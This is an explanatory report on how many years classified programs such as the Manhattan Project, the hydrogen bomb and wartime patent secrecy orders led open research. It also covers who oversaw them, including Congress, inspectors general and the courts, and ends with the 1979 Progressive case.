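# How far classified programs have run ahead of open research, and who oversees them

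## What a classified program is, how a lead is measured, and who the overseers are

Governments have at times discovered or built things in secret years before outsiders could read about or buy them. The best-known cases are nuclear weapons, spy satellites, stealth aircraft and cryptography. A classified program is work run or funded by a government whose content is legally secret and open only to people with security clearance. Open research is work that its makers publish or sell, so outsiders can read, test or build on it.

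This report covers how many years ahead of open research classified programs got, and who, apart from the people running them, could notice when one broke the law, wasted money or failed.

Both questions now bear on military AI. In June 2026 President Trump directed the national security agencies to speed up their development, purchase and use of AI for intelligence and warfighting, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI and a related command-and-control effort, according to *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026). Unlike in most older cases, the strongest technology comes from private companies, but the armed forces run some of their AI models on classified networks that outside researchers cannot access. The evidence on whether a government could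 secretly get years ahead in AI, and who would find out, comes mostly from those older cases. They are largely American and British, because those two governments have declassified the most. Russian and Chinese programs barely appear in the record, but that does not show that they never led.

### Levels of secrecy

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama issued in 2009, sets the current American rules. Officials sort secrets into three levels according to the harm they expect from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. To see information at a given level, a person needs a clearance for that level, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need-to-know, meaning that an official has decided the person requires that particular information for a government task. Two scientists with identical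 clearances in the same organization may therefore have no right to discuss their results with each other.

The order also has limits that matter for AI. Officials may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, and they may not classify basic research without a clear link to national security. Discoveries that a company makes with its own money generally fall outside the system, however sensitive they are.

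A special access program (SAP) is a classified program with stricter access rules than its classification level requires. Only a few officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one without the president's authorization. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees the classification system and is entitled to access these programs. In the most sensitive cases, an agency head can limit that access to ISOO's director.

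Some special access programs (SAPs) are publicly known in outline, while the existence of others is secret. Either way, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to report on them to the defense committees of Congress every year. Waived SAPs are exempt from this written reporting. Only eight of the 535 voting members of Congress, all senior members of the defense committees, may learn of them, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy. The group may be slightly larger in practice, since a U.S. Air Force policy (2017) also includes the committees' staff directors, and the leaders of the intelligence committees when a program falls within their remit.

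Nuclear secrets have a separate legal basis. Congress created a category called Restricted Data in 1946, and the Department of Energy's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* (2018) lists the three subjects it covers: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of the special nuclear material that goes into them; and the use of that material to produce energy. US law treats such information as secret from the moment it exists, even if it is produced privately, whereas ordinary classification does not extend to private work. Historian Alex Wellerstein's *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022) notes that the law would cover a bomb design that a private citizen thought up alone. It is uncertain whether judges would enforce the law against such a person, since the government has mostly avoided testing it in court. The Federation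 of American Scientists' 2021 review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy dates the most recent classification of privately generated nuclear information to 2001.

### Two ways to count a lead

A lead is the open date minus the secret date. The difficulty is that a technology has more than one date of each sort. Michael Joseph and Michael Poznansky, two political scientists, separate the stages in their study of how spy agencies innovate. For Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, a novel idea becomes an innovation only after someone has tested it, decided to develop it and put a working product into the field. Years can pass between the idea and the product, inside a secret program and outside it, so it makes sense to keep two counts:

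- The idea lead is the number of years between a secret discovery and its first open publication by someone else.
- The fielded lead is the number of years between a secret system's entry into use and the first comparable system outside the program.

An invented case shows how much the idea lead and the fielded lead can differ. In 1960 a mathematician at a navy laboratory works out how to pick out the sound of a submarine's engine from the background noise of the sea. A university team independently publishes the same method in 1963, so the idea lead is three years. The navy meanwhile lays cables, sinks microphones and trains operators, and in 1968 it switches on a working network. Nobody else has anything comparable until 1990, so the fielded lead is 22 years.

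Both numbers are correct, but either one alone would mislead. The three-year idea lead makes the secrecy look almost pointless. The 22-year fielded lead suggests that nobody outside the navy understood the method for two decades, when it had been public since 1963. Outsiders lacked the money for an undersea network and a reason to build one. The idea lead can also be the longer of the two. If the navy had filed the method away unused and the university team had not found it until 1985, the idea lead would be 25 years and there would be no fielded lead.

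If a rival government makes the same discovery in secret, the advantage over that rival is gone, but the idea lead keeps growing because nobody has published. A rival's secret network does end the fielded lead. If the navy releases its own method before anyone else finds it, the true idea lead is unknown and the count gives only a minimum. The fielded lead also depends on which networks a historian judges "comparable". One who accepts a foreign network with half the range will get a shorter lead than one who requires an equal. Differences of a year or two between cases therefore mean little.

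### Why the record is lopsided

Only declassified cases can be counted, and the agencies have a lot of influence over which cases are declassified. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the agency that classifies a piece of intelligence also has authority to declassify it. Under Obama's order, records of permanent historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years. But an agency head may exempt information in nine categories, including information that would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, weaken American codes or compromise the state-of-the-art technology in a US weapon. Most exempted records are declassified after 50 years, and agencies can seek approval to keep some classified beyond 75.

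These exemptions apply heavily to the subjects most relevant to this report. In its August 2026 list of approved exemptions, ISOO (2026) allows the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the spy satellites, to use all nine categories at both 25 and 50 years. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, may still use the cryptology exemption at 75 years. Documents containing Restricted Data are never declassified automatically; an Energy Department reviewer has to release them.

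A member of the public can request a declassification review and, if refused, appeal to an interagency panel, whose rulings only the president can overturn. The panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed its deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026). A request must describe the record well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard if the requester doesn't know the program exists. If a record's existence is itself secret, the agency may decline to confirm or deny it.

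It is unclear which way all this biases estimates of the lead. Agencies have an incentive to release their triumphs, and Wellerstein has argued that officials sometimes disclose one secret to stress the importance of keeping others. That would make secret programs look further ahead than they typically were. But some failures have also become public, including a project to turn cats into listening devices and another on psychic spying, both of which Joseph and Poznansky mention.

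Leads that still exist have the opposite effect, because nobody outside can see them. If the invented navy network were moved 37 years later, so that it started work in 2005 and its first outside equivalent arrived in 2027, a historian counting in late 2026 would miss that 22-year lead but might well have found a program of the same age whose lead lasted five years. Short leads end sooner and so can enter the record sooner, which will tend to make recent decades look like a time of short leads whether or not they were. Declassified cases can show that a lead of a given length has happened, but they are much weaker evidence of how common such leads were, and almost no evidence about the present.

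People in secret programs read open journals but publish little, so information flows mainly from open research to classified work. Collier recounts that Northrop, which built the B-2 stealth bomber, drew on a theory of how edges scatter radar waves that its engineers had found in English translations of Soviet technical journals. The Soviet military showed no interest in applying the theory to airplanes. An advance that looks wholly secret from the outside may thus rest on public work by someone who did not know how others were using it.

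Secrecy also slows the people working under it, so this one-way flow does not keep secret programs permanently ahead. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter addressed to the Energy Department's classifiers, describes how this happens. Few people are allowed to review a classified result, and perhaps none of them is expert enough to catch its errors. Need-to-know rules keep colleagues from comparing notes, and teams repeat each other's work. The chapter also cites a judgement that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew significantly after a 1946 decision to release wartime research in both fields. In basic science, several people also tend to make the same important discovery within months of each other. Arthur Compton and Peter Debye, for example, independently discovered the effect in X-ray physics that now bears Compton's name at nearly the same time.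 This suggests that idea leads in basic science should usually be short.

Joseph and Poznansky argue for secrecy. In an open agency, they say, a manager will refuse even a pilot study of a risky idea for fear of being blamed if it goes wrong, whereas secrecy lets a researcher run the study first and come back with evidence. The two accounts can be reconciled because they concern different stages. Secrecy may help a risky idea get its first trial, then hinder it once it needs many people to improve it. Joseph and Poznansky expect secretive agencies to share more widely as a project matures.

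### Who keeps watch

In the United States, four kinds of overseer with some independence from a classified program can investigate it. They differ in whom they answer to and what they can force others to hand over.

An inspector general (IG) is an official who audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. An IG can demand the agency's records and subpoena documents from its contractors, but the heads of the Defense Department and the CIA can halt an inquiry on security grounds. The Pentagon also supervises itself through an internal Special Access Program Oversight Committee, under a directive issued by the Department of Defense (2024).

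Legislative committees answer to their chamber of Congress, and their members answer to voters. The Senate and House intelligence committees, created in 1976 and 1977, oversee the intelligence agencies, while the armed services and appropriations committees cover the military. All of them can subpoena witnesses and documents, and Congress can refuse to fund a program. Members need no background check because their clearances come automatically with their seats, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Expertise is harder to get than a clearance. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* quotes a 1972 law review article saying that often the only people who understand a secret weapon are those with a stake in it, and that Congress may have little choice but to accept their assessment.

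The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is Congress's auditor. It can demand records from most federal agencies and sue to get them, but it has little access to intelligence agencies. In 2001, a senior GAO official quoted by Joseph and Poznansky said that the office could not compel access to foreign intelligence information and had "not actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s".

Federal judges answer to no agency or committee, but they can act only when someone brings a case. Since 1974, judges hearing disputes under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, have been able to read classified documents in private, decide the matter afresh and order the documents released. They rarely order release. According to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, as of 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld on the merits a lower court's decision to reject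 an agency's claim that documents were classified. The only clear exception in that chapter is a 1995 ruling against the FBI.

Unlike all of these, export controls govern what may leave the country. They require a government licence before goods, software or technical knowledge go to foreigners. The officials who grant the licences have no say in whether a secret program at home is lawful or works, but they can affect the length of a lead by slowing a foreign rival. They can do so even with privately developed technology that no official has the power to classify.

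## The atomic bomb and wartime secrecy, 1939–1949

Secrecy about the atomic bomb began before any government had a program to protect. Physicists imposed it on themselves in 1939 and 1940, when the US government was spending almost nothing on the subject. The classified program that followed, the Manhattan Project, tested a bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one four years later.

### Physicists censor themselves

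In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, can split uranium atoms. If each split, or fission, released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and possibly an explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been looking for such a reaction since 1933. According to historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret.

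In February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, France's leading nuclear physicist, suggesting that they might have to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!" In March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back the Columbia papers while Szilard's circle tried again to persuade Joliot. They cabled Paris a detailed plan in which scientists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

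Leading British physicists agreed, but Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by a few refugees. They also needed to publish first to raise money for research on nuclear power. An American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already announced the French result, so the secret seemed lost. Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments in response.

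Once war broke out in September, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but most Americans carried on. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940 and persuaded others to do the same. One was Louis Turner of Princeton. He had realized that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would itself undergo fission. This was the easiest route to a bomb. But in June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process without seeing its connection to fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested.

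Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, made the censorship systematic. That spring and summer he wrote to journal editors, proposing that they send him papers they were unsure about printing. A subcommittee of the National Research Council would read those on uranium and advise whether to print them. Authors whose papers were held back could expect publication later, with the original date attached. No law required anyone to take part. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the account of the bomb project that the US government published in August 1945, called the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication".

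In the spring of 1940, Fermi's group found that carbon would work in a reactor, Turner saw how plutonium could be made, and Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain worked out that a bomb would need only a feasible amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. None of these discoveries became public until August 1945, when the US government released the information itself, so secret research was at least five years ahead of open research on these ideas.

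### Did secrecy mislead the Germans about graphite?

Natural uranium sustains a chain reaction only if a second material, the moderator, slows the neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. In April 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked too. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption in carbon, and German physicists settled on heavy water but never had enough of it. Weart suggested that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

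Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the measurements and reached a different conclusion. Experimenters on both sides let neutrons spread through graphite, measured how far they got, and calculated absorption from the distance. Both sides' calculations used too low a figure for how often carbon atoms scatter neutrons, which made their absorption figures roughly 20 percent too high. The table gives the wartime and corrected figures in millibarns, a unit for how readily an atom absorbs a neutron, so lower is better.

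| Graphite | Wartime figure | Corrected by Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| AGX, United States, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer, United States, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT, United States, late 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

Pure carbon has a neutron absorption cross section of about 3.2 millibarns. Bothe put it at 7.5, which was far too high for carbon but fairly close for the graphite he had. His graphite contained too much boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

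The Germans would have learned little from Fermi's secret figure of 3.0 millibarns, which was exactly what Werner Heisenberg had predicted from theory in 1939. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron in April 1941, and the German army knew about the impurity when it reviewed the program in February 1942. The army concluded that it could not make purer carbon. Petroleum coke, the best raw material, had come from America until January 1940, and German steelmakers were desperately short of every kind of coke. A reactor built from Siemens graphite may have been possible in theory, since a German calculation had put the upper limit for a working reactor at 7.8 millibarns, but Park and colleagues argue that it would have had to be impractically large. Publication might have led Bothe to look for boron a few months earlier, but Germany would still have lacked better coke.

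### What the missing papers told Moscow

A halt in publication can also reveal a secret. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the army, wrote to Stalin that eminent Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission and that something suspicious might be going on, as Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb* recounts. He was right. Time magazine reported that American scientific bodies had openly announced the censorship and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

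The letter probably mattered less than the story suggests, because Soviet leaders had other reasons to take the bomb seriously. In February 1941 the Soviet scientist V.A. Maslov had already urged military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, relying on recent papers mostly published abroad. Soviet spies reported large British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* credits those reports with raising the Kremlin's interest. Stalin approved a small program around the end of 1942. The physicists' silence may have confirmed what he had heard, but the open papers of 1939 and 1940 had already given Soviet scientists the basic idea.

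### Money and factories

American graphite was barely good enough. In January 1941, the same month as Bothe's work, Fermi and Szilard were trying to explain why boron seemed to vanish when they burned their samples. A year later, the Speer Carbon Company provided the solution. It had found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke at a nearby Pennsylvania refinery, and graphite made from it brought Fermi's test pile close to a chain reaction in May 1942.

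Fermi then needed about 250 tons of graphite. Norman Hilberry, a physicist on the project, told the much larger National Carbon Company that he could get the order Priority X, the highest rating in war production. The next day, a liaison official told him that he had "just stopped the entire graphite business". Within a week the government had taken over the company's capacity. National Carbon's engineers ran the furnaces hotter and for longer, and workers had their clothes washed in boron-free soap. The last shipment arrived on 2 December 1942, and Fermi's reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction that day.

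The American bomb project grew from a small start. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects costing about $300,000 in total, according to Smyth, while MIT's radar laboratory alone had a budget of several million. British scientists had by then concluded that a bomb was feasible, and their optimism helped persuade President Roosevelt to expand the work. On 28 December 1942 he approved full-scale factories for separating uranium and making plutonium. The project eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. By February 1945 it employed 120,000 people, and it produced enough material for a test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, about two and a half years after Roosevelt's approval.

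Britain is the best evidence that knowing the physics was not enough to build a bomb. According to the Department of Energy (2010), British scientists had done much of the early theoretical work, but the country could not afford a full program while fighting for survival and reluctantly accepted American leadership. British scientists worked at every Manhattan Project site, yet Britain did not test its own bomb until 1952.

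### The Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the American test. The American lead in deployed weapons was slightly longer, because the Soviet Union had tested a single device and did not yet have a bomb in service.

In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that the Soviets could conceivably have an atomic bomb by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. It was still giving those dates in September 1949, after the first Soviet test. The mid-1953 date implied a lead of eight years from the first American test in July 1945, about twice the actual lead.

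Soviet scientists, the official American account and espionage all helped to shorten the lead. Soviet physics was strong from the start. In 1940, Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak were the first to show that uranium sometimes splits by itself. A RAND team that studied Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 judged the country's nuclear physics as advanced as any, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*. Even with stolen documents, Soviet scientists and engineers still had to build the reactors and factories themselves.

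Smyth's account revealed which ways of making bomb material had worked, which saved its readers, including Soviet scientists, from spending years on dead ends. It left out implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives that the Nagasaki bomb used.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and Soviet spy at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, passed the implosion design to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Manhattan Project officials did not know about the leak, and in an internal history written in 1944, they recorded that they had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information" (Aftergood, 2014, *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

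It is hard to estimate how many years each contribution saved, but the timing suggests that resources were the main constraint. In 1944, after three years of spy reports, the program's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, complained to the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, that the situation was still "completely unsatisfactory". Stalin gave the bomb top priority only after Hiroshima. Even with Fuchs's design and Smyth's account, the Soviet program then needed four years, longer than the Americans had taken from Roosevelt's approval to their first test.

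### Congress pays without looking

Harry Truman, whose committee looked for waste in the war effort, was the senator best placed to investigate the project. In 1943 his staff asked about a huge plant being built near Pasco, Washington, to make plutonium. Secretary of War Henry Stimson telephoned Truman on 17 June. According to the transcript, Stimson described himself as one of "two or three men in the whole world who know about it", and Truman let the matter drop. The War Department also refused to let the committee visit the plant. Truman learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945.

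A few leaders in Congress heard more. In February 1944 Stimson briefed three members of the House: Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin. In June he briefed four senators: the party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and two senior members who dealt with military spending, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. These seven could reassure their colleagues that the money had a purpose, but they had no staff or independent experts to check how the project spent it.

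The other members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it would buy. Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that the War Department drew it from funds for the Army Corps of Engineers and from a vague budget line called "Expediting Production". In closed sessions, officials told a House subcommittee that the large sums were partly for a secret project. In February 1945 Patterson asked another subcommittee for permission to move more money into "Expediting Production" and disclosed that the project had already cost $1.2 billion. He and his colleagues declined to answer several other questions, and the members raised no objection.

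Representative Albert Engel of Michigan was the most persistent critic. He had heard rumors of waste and wanted to visit the sites in 1944, but Patterson talked him out of it. A year later Engel threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, met with Engel and two other Republicans. Patterson said that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that the best scientists and companies in the country were behind it. Afterwards he recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested a tour for two senators and two representatives "of outstanding discretion".

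Such a breakdown might have helped Engel catch padded housing contracts. It would not have let him judge whether the uranium and plutonium factories were worth their cost, or whether the project still made sense as Germany neared defeat. Because the bomb worked, nobody had to explain a $2 billion failure to Congress, which had never examined the plan. Congress did not set up a permanent committee on atomic energy until 1946.

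### What secrecy did to inventors

The wartime government also used secrecy orders to silence thousands of private inventors. A secrecy order forbids an inventor to disclose a patent application, and the patent office will not grant the patent while the order lasts. Congress authorized the orders in July 1940, and violators soon faced up to two years in prison. Economist Daniel Gross estimates in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022) that the patent office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. In fields such as radar and cryptography, the share passed 60 percent in the peak year. The office lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945. The main exceptions were nuclear patents, and Gross leaves the Manhattan Project's patents out of his analysis.

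Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so Gross could not measure its effect by comparing secret and open patents alone. But most of the secrecy orders ended on the same day, so an invention filed in 1940 could spend five years in secrecy, while one filed in 1945 spent only months. Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and year, then checked whether the secret patents did worse relative to open ones if they were filed early in the war. This isolates the effect of longer secrecy as long as officials did not become choosier over time, and he found little sign that they did.

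The orders seem to have worked as a security measure. Gross traced words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books from 1945, when the secrecy ended, but not before. The test can detect public leaks but not spying, which could succeed without anything being published, as Fuchs showed.

Secrecy mainly hurt companies without government research contracts. Their secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940, relative to comparable open patents. Most of the difference came from citing patents filed three or four years later, and it then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed follow-up inventions rather than preventing them permanently. Gross found no such effect among government contractors, who could sometimes get permission to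 share secret inventions with one another.

Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 percent of the terms from open patents appeared there, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The effect on companies' own research lasted longer. A company whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–1950 than one with almost no secret applications, after allowing for their earlier records. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. For companies with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the gap was 67 points at first and 40 by the late 1950s. Some companies may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents.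 Gross thinks it is more likely that they did less research, because large companies are usually the ones that switch to trade secrets, and their patenting fell less. The fields with the most secrecy orders still grew quickly after the war, so the damage to American invention as a whole may have been small.

Congress made the power to issue secrecy orders permanent in 1951, and the number of orders in force rose from 3,435 that summer to 6,149 at the end of 1958. By 1980 no court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

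## Hydrogen bombs and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1979

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced the wartime arrangements with permanent ones. It created the Restricted Data category and set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency under five commissioners, to run the American nuclear program. It also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress to oversee the AEC. The first big discovery under these rules was a working design for a hydrogen bomb.

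### How long the hydrogen bomb stayed secret

A hydrogen bomb fuses light atoms as well as splitting heavy ones. Fusion happens only under conditions so extreme that it takes an atomic bomb to create them. American physicists spent years on a design that did not seem to work. In the spring of 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed a two-stage bomb, in which an atomic bomb sets off a separate fusion stage. Such a bomb has almost no upper limit on its power. The first American test, in November 1952, released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, according to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017). Four other countries later developed hydrogen bombs.

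| Country | First atomic test | First two-stage hydrogen test | Years between the two | Years behind the US hydrogen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6 | 3 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 | 15 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 | 16 |

The earliest trace of the two-stage idea in the Soviet archives is a memo from January 1954, nearly three years after Teller and Ulam's proposal. Where Soviet physicists got the idea is disputed. Klaus Fuchs had told Moscow what he knew about American work on the hydrogen bomb, but he lost contact with it in 1946, when the Americans were still pursuing the wrong design. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in a 1990 article, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) republished, that fallout from the 1952 test may have revealed the essential principle. Scientific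 American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* notes the coincidence that several Soviet physicists seem to have had the idea at the same time, though Hans Bethe, a senior physicist in the American program, called it "a stroke of genius" on Teller's part.

The Soviet records suggest that Soviet designers came up with the two-stage hydrogen bomb independently. Wellerstein and Geist found no sign in them that the designers knew how American bombs worked. Even after the designers had a two-stage bomb of their own, they were unsure whether the American ones used the same principle. Their idea also seems to have grown out of an earlier Soviet bomb. The Soviet security services never claimed credit for it, although doing so would have discredited Andrei Sakharov, the bomb designer who became a dissident. Many records are still missing, so spies or fallout may have given the designers some help.

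The Soviet Union tested that earlier bomb in August 1953. It had one stage and got only about a fifth of its energy from fusion, but it was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. In 1968, Time counted it as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb. By that count, the American lead was nine months, and the Soviet Union was arguably ahead in usable weapons, since an aircraft could drop its bomb while the American device of 1952 weighed 80 tons. The bomb is not in the table because its designers struggled to make it much more powerful at a reasonable cost and abandoned the type once the two-stage bomb worked.

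Britain had to rediscover the idea too, even though its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, because the United States ended classified cooperation with it after the war. The physicist John Ward recalled arriving at the British weapons laboratory in 1955 and being given the "improbable job of uncovering the secret" (Dombey 2020, *John Ward*). Former senior officials at the laboratory told Dombey that the work was collaborative and nobody could claim sole credit. London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* casts doubt on Britain's claim that the bombs it tested in the spring of 1957 were hydrogen bombs. Historians usually date the first real success to that November.

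China and France show how much the pace of development depended on effort. China tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years after its first atomic bomb, while France, a richer country, took eight years. Pierre Billaud, who worked on the French bomb, blames a lack of official support before 1966. He also says a tip from a foreign source then helped France succeed sooner, so not knowing the principle was also an obstacle.

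The classified program's lead in ideas over open research lasted far longer than its lead over the Soviet Union. Outsiders did not publish the two-stage principle until 1979, 28 years after Teller and Ulam proposed it, although four other governments had learned it by 1968.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, managers at Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, began a secret test of how well secrecy still protected the older atomic bomb. They named it the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the managers asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a weapon powerful enough to matter militarily. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

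The physicists could read anything in the open literature and have unclassified calculations run on the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's reactions could give them a hint. The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took nearly three, part-time, and ended with an imaginary test in April 1967.

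James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, told the physicists afterwards that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. A determined government might have needed less time. Two reviewers pointed out that the physicists had chosen the harder of two approaches because it was the more interesting problem, whereas a government might care more about quick results.

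Other governments would also have had disadvantages. Frank placed the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three could have done it. Designing a bomb was also cheap compared with building one. The experiment's report estimated that plutonium plants would cost $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run. The physicists saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

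Although every source was public, the design itself was Restricted Data. The Energy Department still withholds the list of what they read.

### The 1970 task force on secrecy

In late 1969 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, asked a task force how long military secrets last and which ones were worth keeping. Its nine members understood secret work. Teller was one of them, and the physicist Frederick Seitz was the chairman. The task force consulted the director of Livermore and Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear reactor program. The Federation of American Scientists' *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy* describes the panel as "stellar".

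The Defense Science Board (1970) offered what it called a guess that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. It advised the Pentagon to rely on no more than one year of secrecy for vital information. It supported these figures with examples and experience rather than a count of cases.

Its members thought that any reasonably sophisticated group could rediscover many technical secrets once it decided the effort was worthwhile. They also thought that a determined adversary could usually spy successfully on an open society, and they noted that American officials and journalists often leaked secrets. Secrecy might work better against allies than against adversaries, because allies would be less willing to spy.

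The hydrogen bomb fits the five-year guess if the period is measured to when the main rival caught up. The task force also cited Britain and China, saying neither "was long delayed" in getting hydrogen weapons. For China this is true only if the delay is counted from its first atomic bomb in 1964, since its hydrogen bomb came 15 years after the American one. The guess is little help in estimating how long a secret stays out of print. The two-stage principle stayed out of print for 28 years.

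The task force worried at least as much about what secrecy did to American research. Civilian reactor research had sped up greatly after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s, and members doubted that transistors would have developed so well in secret. Laboratories doing highly classified work were finding it harder to recruit the best scientists. One member predicted that if this went on for another decade, American weapons research would be little better than mediocre.

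The members therefore proposed cutting the amount of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent. Research and most early development would be open. Secrecy would apply mainly to detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques, which are harder to rediscover than principles, and would normally expire after one to five years. War plans, intelligence sources and weapons' weaknesses could stay secret for longer. Guards and classifiers could then protect the remaining secrets more strictly.

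The task force was also wary of special access rules, because they limit how many good minds can work on a problem. It examined one research program under such rules, code-named Eighth Card, and concluded that the rules should never have been applied to it. Some members would have preferred complete openness on all subjects, but the task force decided the country would not accept it.

### The *Progressive* case

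In 1979 the government went to court to keep the two-stage principle out of print. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, was preparing to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer who said that all his information was already public. The magazine's editor wanted to show that secrecy was oppressive and ineffective. The government replied that some of the material had never been published, and that even public facts could become secret when combined.

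Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, halted publication of the article on 9 March and issued a longer-lasting injunction later that month, which to his knowledge was the first order of its kind in American history. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large, sophisticated industry and many skilled people. But he found ideas in it that he could not find in the open literature, and thought they could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would fail.

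Warren also argued that the information could hardly be easy to get, because only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. This is weak evidence, because most countries had no atomic bomb to start from. The five countries that had tested an atomic bomb by 1964 all had a hydrogen bomb by 1968.

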